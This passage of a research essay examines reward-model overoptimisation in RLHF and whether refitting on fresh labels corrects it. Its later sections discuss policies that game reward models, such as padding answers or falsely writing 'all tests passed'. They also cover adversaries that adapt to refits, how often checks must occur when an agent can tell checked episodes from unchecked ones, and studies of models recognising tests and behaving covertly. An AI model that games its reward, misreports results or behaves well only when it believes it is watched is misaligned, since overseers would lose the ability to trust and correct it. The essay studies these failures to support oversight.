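On real Python code this advantage disappeared. The 240 on-policy labels, which were on the judge's picks, scored 0.144, and 720 random labels scored 0.170, a difference that could easily be chance. This was an easier test for the on-policy labels, because they were compared with three times as many random labels rather than ten times as many. With 720 labels of each kind, the on-policy labels still scored lower, at 0.147.

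Reddy M and Karmakar's remaining guess is that on-policy labels correct the scores of the selected programs but make the ranking of other programs worse. This could matter more on real code, where one judge had to cover hundreds of different problems, than in the artificial tests, where each task had its own judge. They had also suspected that the judge for real code was too weak to pick programs worth labelling, but on-policy labels helped even a very weak judge in the artificial tests. Another suspicion was that the on-policy labels covered too few kinds of program, but a half-and-half mixture did no better.

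If that guess is right, developers who label only the newest outputs may damage the reward model elsewhere. The guess would also fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling labels from all rounds works best, though they used much more capable reward models. Nobody has tested the explanation directly.

### Restraint between refits

A developer who can't refit often can instead limit how far the policy moves before the next refit. The usual tool is a penalty on KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues varied this penalty, it made the gold reward level off sooner but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. In other words, it worked like stopping early. (They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

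A correction aimed at one known weakness can fail to reduce overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, win rates closely followed Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with about half the error of a simple quadratic fit. These methods therefore overoptimise too. Adding a correction for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but did not relieve the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

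Developers can re-anchor these methods too, by collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs during training. According to Wolf and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied how many labels this saves. It is still unclear whether re-anchoring prevents the later decline or only postpones it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through it. The directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle θ.

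Optimisation first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, which is a limit on what any policy can do, and must then move along it. It takes whichever direction along the face still raises the proxy, even if that lowers the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so harm becomes more likely as optimisation pressure grows.

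The rate at which the proxy improves per unit of distance falls at each turn. The rule is to stop when this rate drops below sin θ times its initial value. If the developer believes that θ is at most 30°, optimisation should stop once the rate has halved. If new labels reduce that bound to 10°, optimisation can continue further, until the rate falls to about 17% of its initial value.

In thousands of runs in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every one of these falls when Karwowski and colleagues gave it the correct angle. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the reward might fall under any reward function within the angle θ. In the random environments, the average loss was about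 10% but the median was only 0.1%, so most runs lost almost nothing and some lost a great deal.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that such a rule could also show developers when they need more information about the true reward. Instead of refitting on a fixed schedule, developers would train until the rule triggered a stop, collect labels, refit and carry on. This seems a better use of human attention, since it would put the labels where the proxy becomes unreliable. But the paper only begins to explore the idea, and large systems would need rough estimates of the visit counts, which can be noisy and take a lot of computation.

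The rule also depends on a correct bound on θ. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the policy may do as much harm as it would have without the rule. Labels on familiar behaviour could easily give too small a bound, because they miss errors in situations no earlier policy had reached.

### Reduced or only delayed

Re-anchoring plausibly reduces extremal failure if the steps are short, the labels are on-policy and the developer resets the policy each round, and otherwise only delays it. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

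The case for resetting is the strongest, because Wolf and colleagues compared policies that differed mainly in whether they started again. But resetting may be unnecessary if the steps are short. The policy in the refitted code run did well through 15 refits without ever going back to its starting point. On the hill, a policy that takes 4-unit steps can stay near the peak indefinitely without a reset. Resetting matters when a policy has gone so far that better rewards can no longer bring it back, which seems to have happened to the policies that Wolf and colleagues continued from round to round.

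The evidence for short steps is mostly theoretical. The overstatement on the hill grows with the square of the step length, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only for short steps. Neither of the two refitting experiments varied step length alone.

On-policy labels clearly helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiment and in the artificial programs, but not on real code. Developers should probably mix them with older labels until somebody explains the difference.

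Even when all three conditions hold, "reduced" applies only to the range of optimisation pressure that the experiments covered. After four rounds, some overoptimisation remained and the mismatch between proxy and gold scores still grew at high KL, so a developer who keeps optimising within a round will probably meet the same failure later.

### When the correction comes too late

The hill looks quite safe with 4-unit steps, since the goal never falls below 4.8 once the policy is near the peak. But suppose anything beyond x = 11 does permanent damage. The slope at x = 8 is 0.2, so even with accurate labels the policy keeps increasing x, and it reaches 12 before the next refit. The new labels correctly reverse its direction, but the damage has already occurred.

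Steps of 1 unit or less would have prevented this, because the policy reverses or stops at the first refit at or beyond 10. But the developer doesn't know about the threshold and has no particular reason to run four times as many refits.

Taking smaller steps as the slope flattens is a precaution that sacrifices less. If each step is 4 times the current slope, the policy goes from 0 to 4, 6.4, 7.84 and 8.70, and keeps approaching 10 without passing it. After four steps the goal is already at 4.92, so the developer gives up very little, and the policy never gets near the threshold.

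This precaution works only because the permanent damage begins beyond the peak. If it began at x = 7, the policy would cross the threshold on its third step, when the slope was still 0.36. Every label up to that point would be accurate and would support continuing. This is a pure change of regime, and refitting more often wouldn't help, because no label from before the threshold contains any sign of it.

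During training, a failure like this is usually reversible. The policies that never recovered in Wolf and colleagues' experiment did no lasting harm, because the researchers still had the starting model. But restoring an earlier copy would not repair damage that a deployed model had already done to, for example, a power grid.

For systems that act in the world, developers can collect some labels in advance by testing the policy in a simulation or having people judge its proposed actions. A simulation helps only if it includes the change of regime, which requires somebody to have anticipated that change. People who judge proposed actions have to predict their consequences, which is hardest in situations nobody has seen before.

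## Causal failure: when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal

A policy can fail even when its answers stay within the range already seen. For example, if it pads short answers to an ordinary length, their scores go up but they are no more useful. This is causal failure, because length was correlated with quality in the old answers but did not cause it.

### Selecting and intervening

Suppose informative answers tend to be longer. A developer who draws 100 answers and keeps the longest is selecting, and that answer is probably more informative than average. Adding three paragraphs to an answer is an intervention, and the developer can't predict its effect from the correlation in the old answers. Garrabrant's test for causal failure is therefore whether the failure disappears when the developer only selects.

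Gao and colleagues blur this distinction. They describe causal failure as a case where selecting on a feature such as length doesn't improve the answer, even though informativeness contributes to both length and quality. But if informativeness makes answers longer, selecting longer answers also selects more informative ones. Some of the chosen answers will be long only because of padding, which is the kind of noise that produces regressional failure. By Garrabrant's test, their best-of-N runs should have contained hardly any causal failure, while their reinforcement learning runs could have contained a lot.

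The line between selection and causal intervention is less sharp for reinforcement learning. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty reweights the starting model's answers in favour of high scores, which is a form of selection. Real training only approximates that policy. It adjusts parameters that affect many answers at once, and the model may learn a general habit of adding a closing summary much more easily than it learns more about the subject.

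Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal failure doesn't require a mistake about the original relation. Someone with an accurate model of wind speeds can build so many windmills in one place that they change the wind. Mateusz calls this a "non-interference failure" and objects that, strictly, no intervention can break a complete causal diagram, so the diagram must have left something out. On either account, collecting more labels on the old answers won't help, because the existing labels were correct.

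### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failure by where the intervention happens.

The first place to intervene is a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In the starting model's answers, research time might affect both accuracy and the number of sources cited. If training pushes research time to the maximum for every question, accuracy and source counts both rise. But the remaining differences in source counts now come from other things, such as how much has been written on the topic, so counting sources no longer helps to pick the better answer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which pupils' scores on two tests correlate less. The result isn't necessarily worse than before, but further optimisation may gain little or do harm.

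An intervention can also act on an intermediary, a step in the causal chain from the goal to the proxy. A model tends to write more confidently when its answer is correct, and confident writing gets a higher score. If training makes every answer confident, scores rise but the answers are no more accurate. Readers also can no longer use tone to tell which answers might be guesses.

Finally, an intervention can change the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Similarly, a coding model might write "all tests passed" into the results file. This is causal failure if the model does it only because training reinforced whatever raised the score, but adversarial failure if the model does it to pursue its own aims.

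How much new labels help depends on the case. After an intervention on a shared cause, they will usually show that the old correlation has weakened. When the proxy is confident wording, they help only if labellers can check the facts. A labeller who runs the tests will catch the false report at once, but one who only reads the results file will reward it.

### What a fresh comparison can show

In an invented example, an answer contains s useful sentences and p sentences of padding. People want only the useful ones, so the goal is G = s, but the reward model's only input is the total length, s + p. In the starting model's answers, s has variance 1 and p has variance 0.25, and the two are independent. The best-fitting weight on length is the share of the variance in length that comes from useful sentences, which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Each extra sentence of padding then adds 0.8 to the score and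 nothing to G, so training adds padding.

Each row of the table shows the weight on length after a refit on only that row's comparisons. In the last column, labellers give each sentence of padding half the credit of a useful sentence.

| Answers that labellers compare | Weight if labellers ignore padding | Weight if labellers give half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the starting model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
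| Two new answers, each with ten more sentences of padding | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two new answers with widely varying padding (variance 4) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| An answer and a padded copy of it | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the labels are fresh, on-policy and accurate, but the refit changes nothing because both answers in every pair contain the same extra padding. The usual re-anchoring loop samples both answers from the current policy, so once a habit has spread to every answer, comparisons can't reveal it. Comparing new answers with old ones would reveal it, as would ratings on a fixed scale if the developer pooled them with ratings of the old answers.

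The last column shows a different problem, anchor error. Labellers who give half credit never push the weight below 0.5, no matter how the developer chooses the pairs.

A real reward model reads the whole text and could learn to recognise padding, but only from pairs of answers with different amounts of it. Re-anchoring therefore reduces causal failure when the compared answers differ in the feature that training changed and labellers judge that difference correctly. Otherwise it has no effect on the failure, or makes it worse if the new labellers like padding more than the old ones did.

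### Cues that raters share

How well labellers judge the difference depends a good deal on the cue. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Confident wording also raised their confidence. Labellers working under those conditions will tend to reward length and confident wording in every round.

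Some length bias comes from careless labelling, which a second look can correct. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched a public Anthropic dataset for labels that had pushed a reward model towards favouring length. Annotators, some of them the paper's own authors, then judged the pairs again without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. In the suspicious pairs, the response the original labeller chose often contained factual errors, and the rejected one was more accurate.

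*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

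The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people more than half the time. People could evidently discount these two cues when nothing else differed. But in a sample of the reward models' training data, labellers chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. This fits the last row of the table, since a pair of answers that differ in one feature can correct a mistake that ordinary pairs would repeat.

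Lists are a harder case. In the training data, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and in the isolated pairs people preferred lists about as much as the reward models did. Fresh labels would therefore confirm the reward models' preference. They can't show whether that preference is an error, because that depends on whether lists make answers easier to use or merely make them look organised.

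*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a weaker human preference for formatting. Two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown (headers, bullets and bold text) and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of five language model judges chose it almost every time. Sixty verdicts from two people are too few to rule out that readers are indifferent. The paper also defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. That definition is sensible for testing an automatic judge, but it excludes any bias that people do share.

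### Training reward models on altered answers

Several recent methods try to build causal knowledge into the reward model. The simplest makes the model's score statistically independent of a suspect feature such as length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a penalty during training. Ideally the method would compare each response with a version that differed only in length, but the paper notes that nobody can easily turn a 100-word response into a 50-word one without changing anything else. The method therefore uses independence as a substitute, which the paper acknowledges is necessary but not sufficient for the right kind of reward model. Enforcing independence can also make the score less accurate. In the padding example, useful sentences make an answer longer, so a score unrelated to length would have to ignore some of the real quality.

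Bharadwaj and colleagues added altered answers to the training data instead. Where neither answer in a pair had the suspect feature, a language model rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and the reward model learned to prefer the original winner. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't favoured these two features more than people did. No person judged the new pairs, so the method depends on the developers' assumption that each feature was bad.

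In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method for training a reward model without listing the features it should ignore. Crome asks a language model which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then has it write versions of an answer that are better or worse in just one of them. These pairs teach the reward model which qualities should affect the score. Crome also puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the reward model not to favour one merely because it is longer or neater.

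On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 87.8% with Crome, 82.5% with a rival method and 81.2% with ordinary training. Crome also beat the rival on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve an answer's meaning.

The best-of-N results are weaker evidence about causal failure. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers chosen by Crome beat those chosen by the ordinary reward model 28% to 14% at N = 4 and 45% to 22% at N = 32. At both values of N, Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so there is no sign that its advantage grows with optimization pressure. Best-of-N also only selects among answers the model has already produced, and by Garrabrant's test, selection removes the failure Crome is meant to prevent. A better test would train a policy against the reward model and have people judge the answers.

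Crome's theory assumes that good features never cause irrelevant ones, but length violates this assumption whenever more information makes an answer longer. The tie labels for answers paired with unrelated questions are partly meant to cover such cases. The method also uses a language model to name what people care about, which moves part of the anchor from people to a model that may rely on false cues of its own.

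*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. It reports that the resulting model is much less sensitive to length in mathematical answers and to sycophancy in dialogue.

### When the data respond to the model

So far the labels have come from a policy that already had the bad habit. But each refit also changes the policy, which changes the data for the next refit. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop in general. In its introductory example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

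They illustrate the theory with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, a feature X is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the model predicts success with probability 1/2 + θX, and the actual chance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.1X + 0.3\,\theta X.$$

The last term is the effect of the prediction on the outcome. The loss is the average squared error. Each retraining fits θ to data that the previous θ produced, so the new value is 0.1 + 0.3θ.

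| Stage | θ | Prediction when X = 1 | Actual chance when X = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2340 |
| After two | 0.13 | 0.630 | 0.639 | 0.2308 |
| After three | 0.139 | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.2299 |
| Stable point | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 |
| Best value | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2250 |

Retraining settles at 0.143, where prediction and outcome agree, but the best value is 0.25. That prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. A developer who started at 0.25 and retrained would move to 0.175 and then towards 0.143, getting a worse result each time. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it cannot account for the different data that a different model would have produced.

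Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. In plain terms, the data must respond weakly to the model, and the loss must have a well-defined minimum. In the coin example, each retraining cuts the distance to the stable point by 70%.

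If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model's prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting one half would be best.

The stable point and the best point are close together when the data respond weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how much the loss changes when a data point moves. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) covers a similar loop in which the data respond to the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and its goal is also a stable point.

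The larger problem for re-anchoring is that even the best model is best only at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, who respond by changing features such as their number of open credit lines. The simulation assumes these changes don't affect whether anyone defaults. When applicants respond weakly enough, retraining converges and the bank's model fits its current applicants, but nobody has become more likely to repay. Similarly, a reward model could be stable and perfectly accurate in scoring a policy that pads every answer.

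### Gaming and improvement

Performative prediction describes how the data shift but not why. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it assumes the response is smooth, whereas other models start from what people want. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) take the second approach in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* and ask whether people who respond to a decision rule get better at what the rule is supposed to measure.

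They define the improvement from a rule as the average true quality after people adapt to it, minus the average before. If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skills. Data on past applicants could look identical in both cases.

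Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Suppose a developer knows which pairs of variables are directly linked, but not which variable in each pair affects the other. If the developer had a procedure that finds an improving rule whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure, they could use it once per link to find the direction of every link. For each link, the developer treats one variable as the goal and lets people change only the other. An improving rule exists only if the variable people can change affects the goal. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect, which holds in many standard models but not all. Since observation alone can't generally reveal these directions, it can't generally produce good incentives either. The paper adds that this limit doesn't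 apply to developers who can run experiments.

Miller and colleagues show that a reward model can sometimes benefit from using a feature that doesn't cause quality, because people may find it easiest to raise the feature by improving what causes it. For example, a language model might be rewarded for accurate-looking citations, which don't themselves make its answer any truer. Accuracy improves if the easiest way to produce them is to look things up, but not if inventing them is easier. For a policy, "easy" roughly means what training can reach with small changes, which a developer would have to find out by trying.

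### Getting evidence about the effect

The most direct evidence comes from changing one feature at random and asking people to compare the results. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs are close to this, and a developer could make similar pairs from the current policy's answers in every round. Changing only one feature is difficult, however. Srivastava and colleagues tried having a language model paraphrase answers, and warned that the paraphrase could also alter the content that mattered.

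Random assignment can help with prompts too. What chatbot users want affects both what they ask and which answer they prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this with users who care about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varies how often the type of prompt matches the user's aim. If the match is perfect, the data contain no case of one group judging the other's questions, so a reward model can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the user. New labels from the same users would have the same gap, but assigning questions to labellers at random would fill it.

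Outcomes measured later do not depend on the labellers' first impressions. A developer can check whether the code still works a month later or whether the user had to ask the same question again. This evidence takes time to collect, and many answers have no recordable outcome.

A third option is to hide the cue from the labellers. This is easy for formatting, since a developer can show every answer as plain text, although labellers then can't judge whether the formatting helped. Length is harder to hide because shortening an answer means leaving something out.

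To test whether any of this works, we need to know how large the labellers' bias was. *BA-DPO* (2026) therefore introduces a known bias. Its starting policy signs answers with names from different groups equally often, and simulated annotators favour some of the names, so any preference in the trained policy must come from the labels. The paper also runs an experiment with real annotators. In that experiment, it measures formatting at matched lengths, because a policy could otherwise appear less biased just by writing shorter answers.

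All of these checks except later outcomes need somebody to suspect a particular feature first. For unnoticed habits, the easiest precaution is probably to include some of the starting model's answers in each round of comparisons. If labellers prefer the new answers much less often than the reward model predicts, part of the gain in score doesn't reflect a real improvement, even if nobody yet knows which habit produced it.

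## Adversarial failure: an optimiser that adapts to each new anchor

In adversarial failure, the optimiser, or an agent somewhere in the system, responds to each correction with behaviour that the last round of labels didn't cover. The remedies for causal failure rely on a bad habit staying the same while people look for it. For example, a policy that pads its answers will keep padding them whether or not anyone is about to compare them with older answers.

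Blind search can also produce a new exploit after each refit, but this is repeated causal or extremal failure rather than adversarial failure. Reinforcement learning keeps whatever scores well, so after a refit removes the reward for one exploit, the policy may find another by chance. The new exploit shows up in the policy's outputs as soon as it starts to raise the score, and the next batch of on-policy labels can catch it.

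An agent that models the correction process is harder to correct. It can take into account which outputs people will look at and what the next refit will do, so the outputs people label may not be a fair sample of its behaviour. The case for on-policy labels depends on that sample being fair.

### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure according to whether the evaluator rewards the agent. An agent can exploit the evaluator's choice of metric even without a reward, and they call this case Campbell's law, after the social scientist Donald Campbell. The evaluator's metric is again its goal plus an unrelated part, X. The agent knows this and first selects options by its own metric, $M_A = G_A \times X$, where $G_A$ is the agent's goal.

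In an invented example, a contractor submits building designs and a client picks the one with the highest score. Each design gets +1 if it suits the client and −1 if it doesn't, then another +1 if its presentation is glossy or −1 if it is plain. The contractor submits only high-profit designs with glossy presentations and low-profit designs with plain ones.

| Design | Presentation | Contractor's profit | Client's score |
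|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Glossy | High | 2 |
| Good | Plain | Low | 0 |
| Bad | Glossy | High | 0 |
| Bad | Plain | Low | −2 |

Half of the submitted designs are highly profitable, the same share as among all possible designs, so a client who looked for a bias towards profit in the submissions would find none. The bias appears only when the client selects. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point with a correlation between $G_A$ and $M_A$ that is zero at first and becomes positive once the evaluator selects. (It starts at exactly zero only if X averages zero, a condition they leave out.)

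If the client learns to ignore presentation, the two good designs score equally and the contractor loses its advantage. But the contractor can then link profit to something else that the score rewards by mistake.

In the story behind the cobra effect, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Formally, the evaluator adds its metric to the agent's existing goal, and the agent raises the metric through another cause, which the evaluator had never observed or which had always been constant. Nobody bred cobras before the bounty, so earlier data on dead cobras could not have revealed the problem.

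RLHF has the same structure, because training adds the proxy to whatever aims the policy already has. If the policy has no aims, the result is blind search, but a policy with aims of its own may also choose which exploits to use and when.

### When the evaluator moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game with two moves. An evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether to change the features that the rule uses, which has a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a person who would be rejected will change their features if doing so gets them accepted at a cost of less than 2. The evaluator wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything.

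Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books their parents own, which correlates with success at school. Parents can respond by filling the attic with unread books. Suppose, using invented numbers, that families own between 0 and 300 books, evenly spread, and that the school wants pupils whose parents originally owned more than 100. Each extra book costs 0.02, so a family will buy up to 99.

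| Books required | Families who get in | Families wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Those who started with more than 0 | 33% |
| 150 | Those who started with more than 50 | 17% |
| 200 | Those who started with more than 100 | 0% |

A school that starts by requiring 100 books and refits to its latest results will raise the requirement gradually. Families who buy books end up exactly at the requirement, and as long as most of them are unsuitable, rejecting the whole group reduces errors. At 150, half of the group is suitable, so raising the requirement further no longer reduces errors on the current data, and refitting stops with 17% of families wrongly admitted. A school that anticipated the purchases would set the requirement at 200 from the start and admit the right families, although many of them would have to buy books they don't need.

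The evaluator can anticipate gaming only if it knows how hard the proxy is to game. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost function, which measures this difficulty, has a fairly simple form. They also prove that the problem is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimated cost function was partly wrong. But if books were free, every family would get in, whatever the requirement. A language model can change its wording very easily, so anticipating its response won't fix a proxy that depends on wording.

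More frequent refits leave the agent less time to exploit each version. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that frequent refits also change the agent's best strategy. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past the current version. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers are moving first, and they do best by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted.

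Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study that observed drivers logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard setting, where agents can change their features but not their true quality, both the evaluator and the agents prefer that the agents move first. In RLHF, though, the policy usually updates many times between refits of the reward model, so the developer, as the slower side, moves first and the policy can adapt fully to each reward model.

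### A test against an adversary that expects refits

Reddy M and Karmakar tested refitting against an adversary, a search program designed to respond to each refit. The test used the short artificial programs from their larger labelling experiment, again with a learned judge as the proxy and real runs as the gold reward. The adversary spent 300 steps changing its program to raise the judge's score. Every 25 steps, the researchers ran 25 of the programs it had recently visited and refitted the judge to the results. When the adversary detected a refit, it moved to programs unlike any the researchers had run.

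The hacking gap, averaged over 100 tasks, was 0.039 with the refitted judge and 0.264 with a frozen one. The gold reward was 0.279 with the refitted judge and 0.206 with the frozen one. The refitted judge had up to 300 extra labels per task, but these probably explain little of the difference, because extra labels on random programs helped very little elsewhere in the study.

Refitting nearly eliminated the judge's overestimate, but the programs were still not very good. When the judge ran every candidate instead of predicting the result, the gold reward reached 0.59 to 0.68, depending on the adversary.

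Reddy M and Karmakar registered their criteria in advance, and refitting met only some of them. It had to beat the frozen judge against three adversaries, the other two being an evolutionary search and a simple hill climber. Against the hill climber, the gold reward was 0.207 with refits and 0.211 without. They traced this to a flaw in the climber, which kept comparing new candidates with a score from before the refit and so stopped moving. After they fixed it, the gold reward was 0.282 with refits and 0.211 without. Their explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the result.

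The set-up favoured re-anchoring in several ways:

- The labels came from running the programs, so the adversary could not corrupt them.
- The researchers checked the adversary's own recent programs, and it had no way to behave differently while they were looking.
- Programs had at most ten symbols, so a few labels covered a good deal of the territory around each one.
- The checks were frequent, with only 25 steps between them.
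- The adversary followed a fixed rule. Reddy M and Karmakar did not test one that had learned from experience how to deal with refits.

Deliberate deception worked badly in their experiments with language models. They told a model to write code that looked right but was subtly wrong, but most of the code worked, so they couldn't tell whether the judge was easy to fool. Another model saw the judge's score after each of four revisions, and its score fell from 0.679 to 0.567. Picking the most overrated of 32 honest attempts gave an average hacking gap of 0.53. Blind selection was the greater danger in these tests, but they expect that to change once the adversary becomes more capable than the judge.

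### The alarm that didn't work

A developer facing an adversary would like to know when to check more often. Reddy M and Karmakar proposed using the reward model's error on fresh labels as an alarm, but in their refitted training run on Python code, that error was almost uncorrelated with the hacking gap (a rank correlation of 0.06 over 15 refits). Its correlation with the difference in gap between the frozen and refitted runs was −0.40, which has the wrong sign but could be chance. Fifteen measurements from one run can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, the alarm gave no useful warning even though that policy wasn't trying to avoid detection. Until there is a better alarm, developers can't safely wait for a warning before they check.

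### How often to check

The alternative is to check at random. Suppose that gaming gains an agent 1 in an episode that nobody checks and costs it 9 in an episode that somebody does. If a share q of episodes gets a check, gaming gains on average

$$(1 - q) - 9q = 1 - 10q.$$

Gaming the anchor stops benefiting the optimiser on average once the developer checks more than one episode in ten. In general, the share of episodes checked has to exceed the gain from gaming divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught.

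With enough checks, training will discourage gaming even in a policy that has no aims of its own and doesn't weigh the consequences, because reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common when its average reward is higher than the alternative's.

It does require that the agent can't tell which episodes the developer will check. Suppose the agent can guess whether the developer will check an episode, is equally accurate for checked and unchecked episodes, and games only when it expects no check. The table shows how many episodes the developer would then have to check, or how large the penalty would have to be if the developer kept checking 10%.

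| Accuracy of the agent's guess | Checks needed with a penalty of 9 | Penalty needed with 10% checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 10% | 9 |
| 70% | 21% | 21 |
| 80% | 31% | 36 |
| 90% | 50% | 81 |
| 99% | 92% | 891 |

Checking takes several times as much effort even when the agent is only fairly good at recognising which episodes are checked. It could take more still, because the agent could game only the episodes it is most confident are unchecked.

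### Can models recognise tests?

Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

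If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, that range corresponds to an accuracy of about 69% to 81%. In the example above, the developer would then have to check roughly 20% to 32% of episodes.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the models in the study. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Most of their tests were also standard benchmarks, which are easier to recognise than a check designed to be a surprise. Models also often mistake real use for a test. In one part of the study, six models gave real coding sessions an average test score of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that games only when it concludes it isn't being tested would behave well in many of those sessions. On the other hand, a model might hide its ability by answering dishonestly,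 which the study didn't test. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also already have successors.

There is also evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

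In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes experiments that separate the two explanations. He reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This suggests that some good test results overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere, though it doesn't show by how much.

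Models may learn this kind of reasoning without anybody training them to deceive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. According to OpenAI, it increased in o3 during capabilities-focused training and appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and an honest model might do it to work out what a task requires.

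Models' written remarks about being tested have not become steadily more common. Forkast, a news site, reported in July 2026 that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from an earlier GPT-5.5 version. The newer model may think about tests less, or it may think about them without writing those thoughts down. Li and colleagues regard written remarks as a lower bound on awareness, since some models make them in under 1% of cases but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware.

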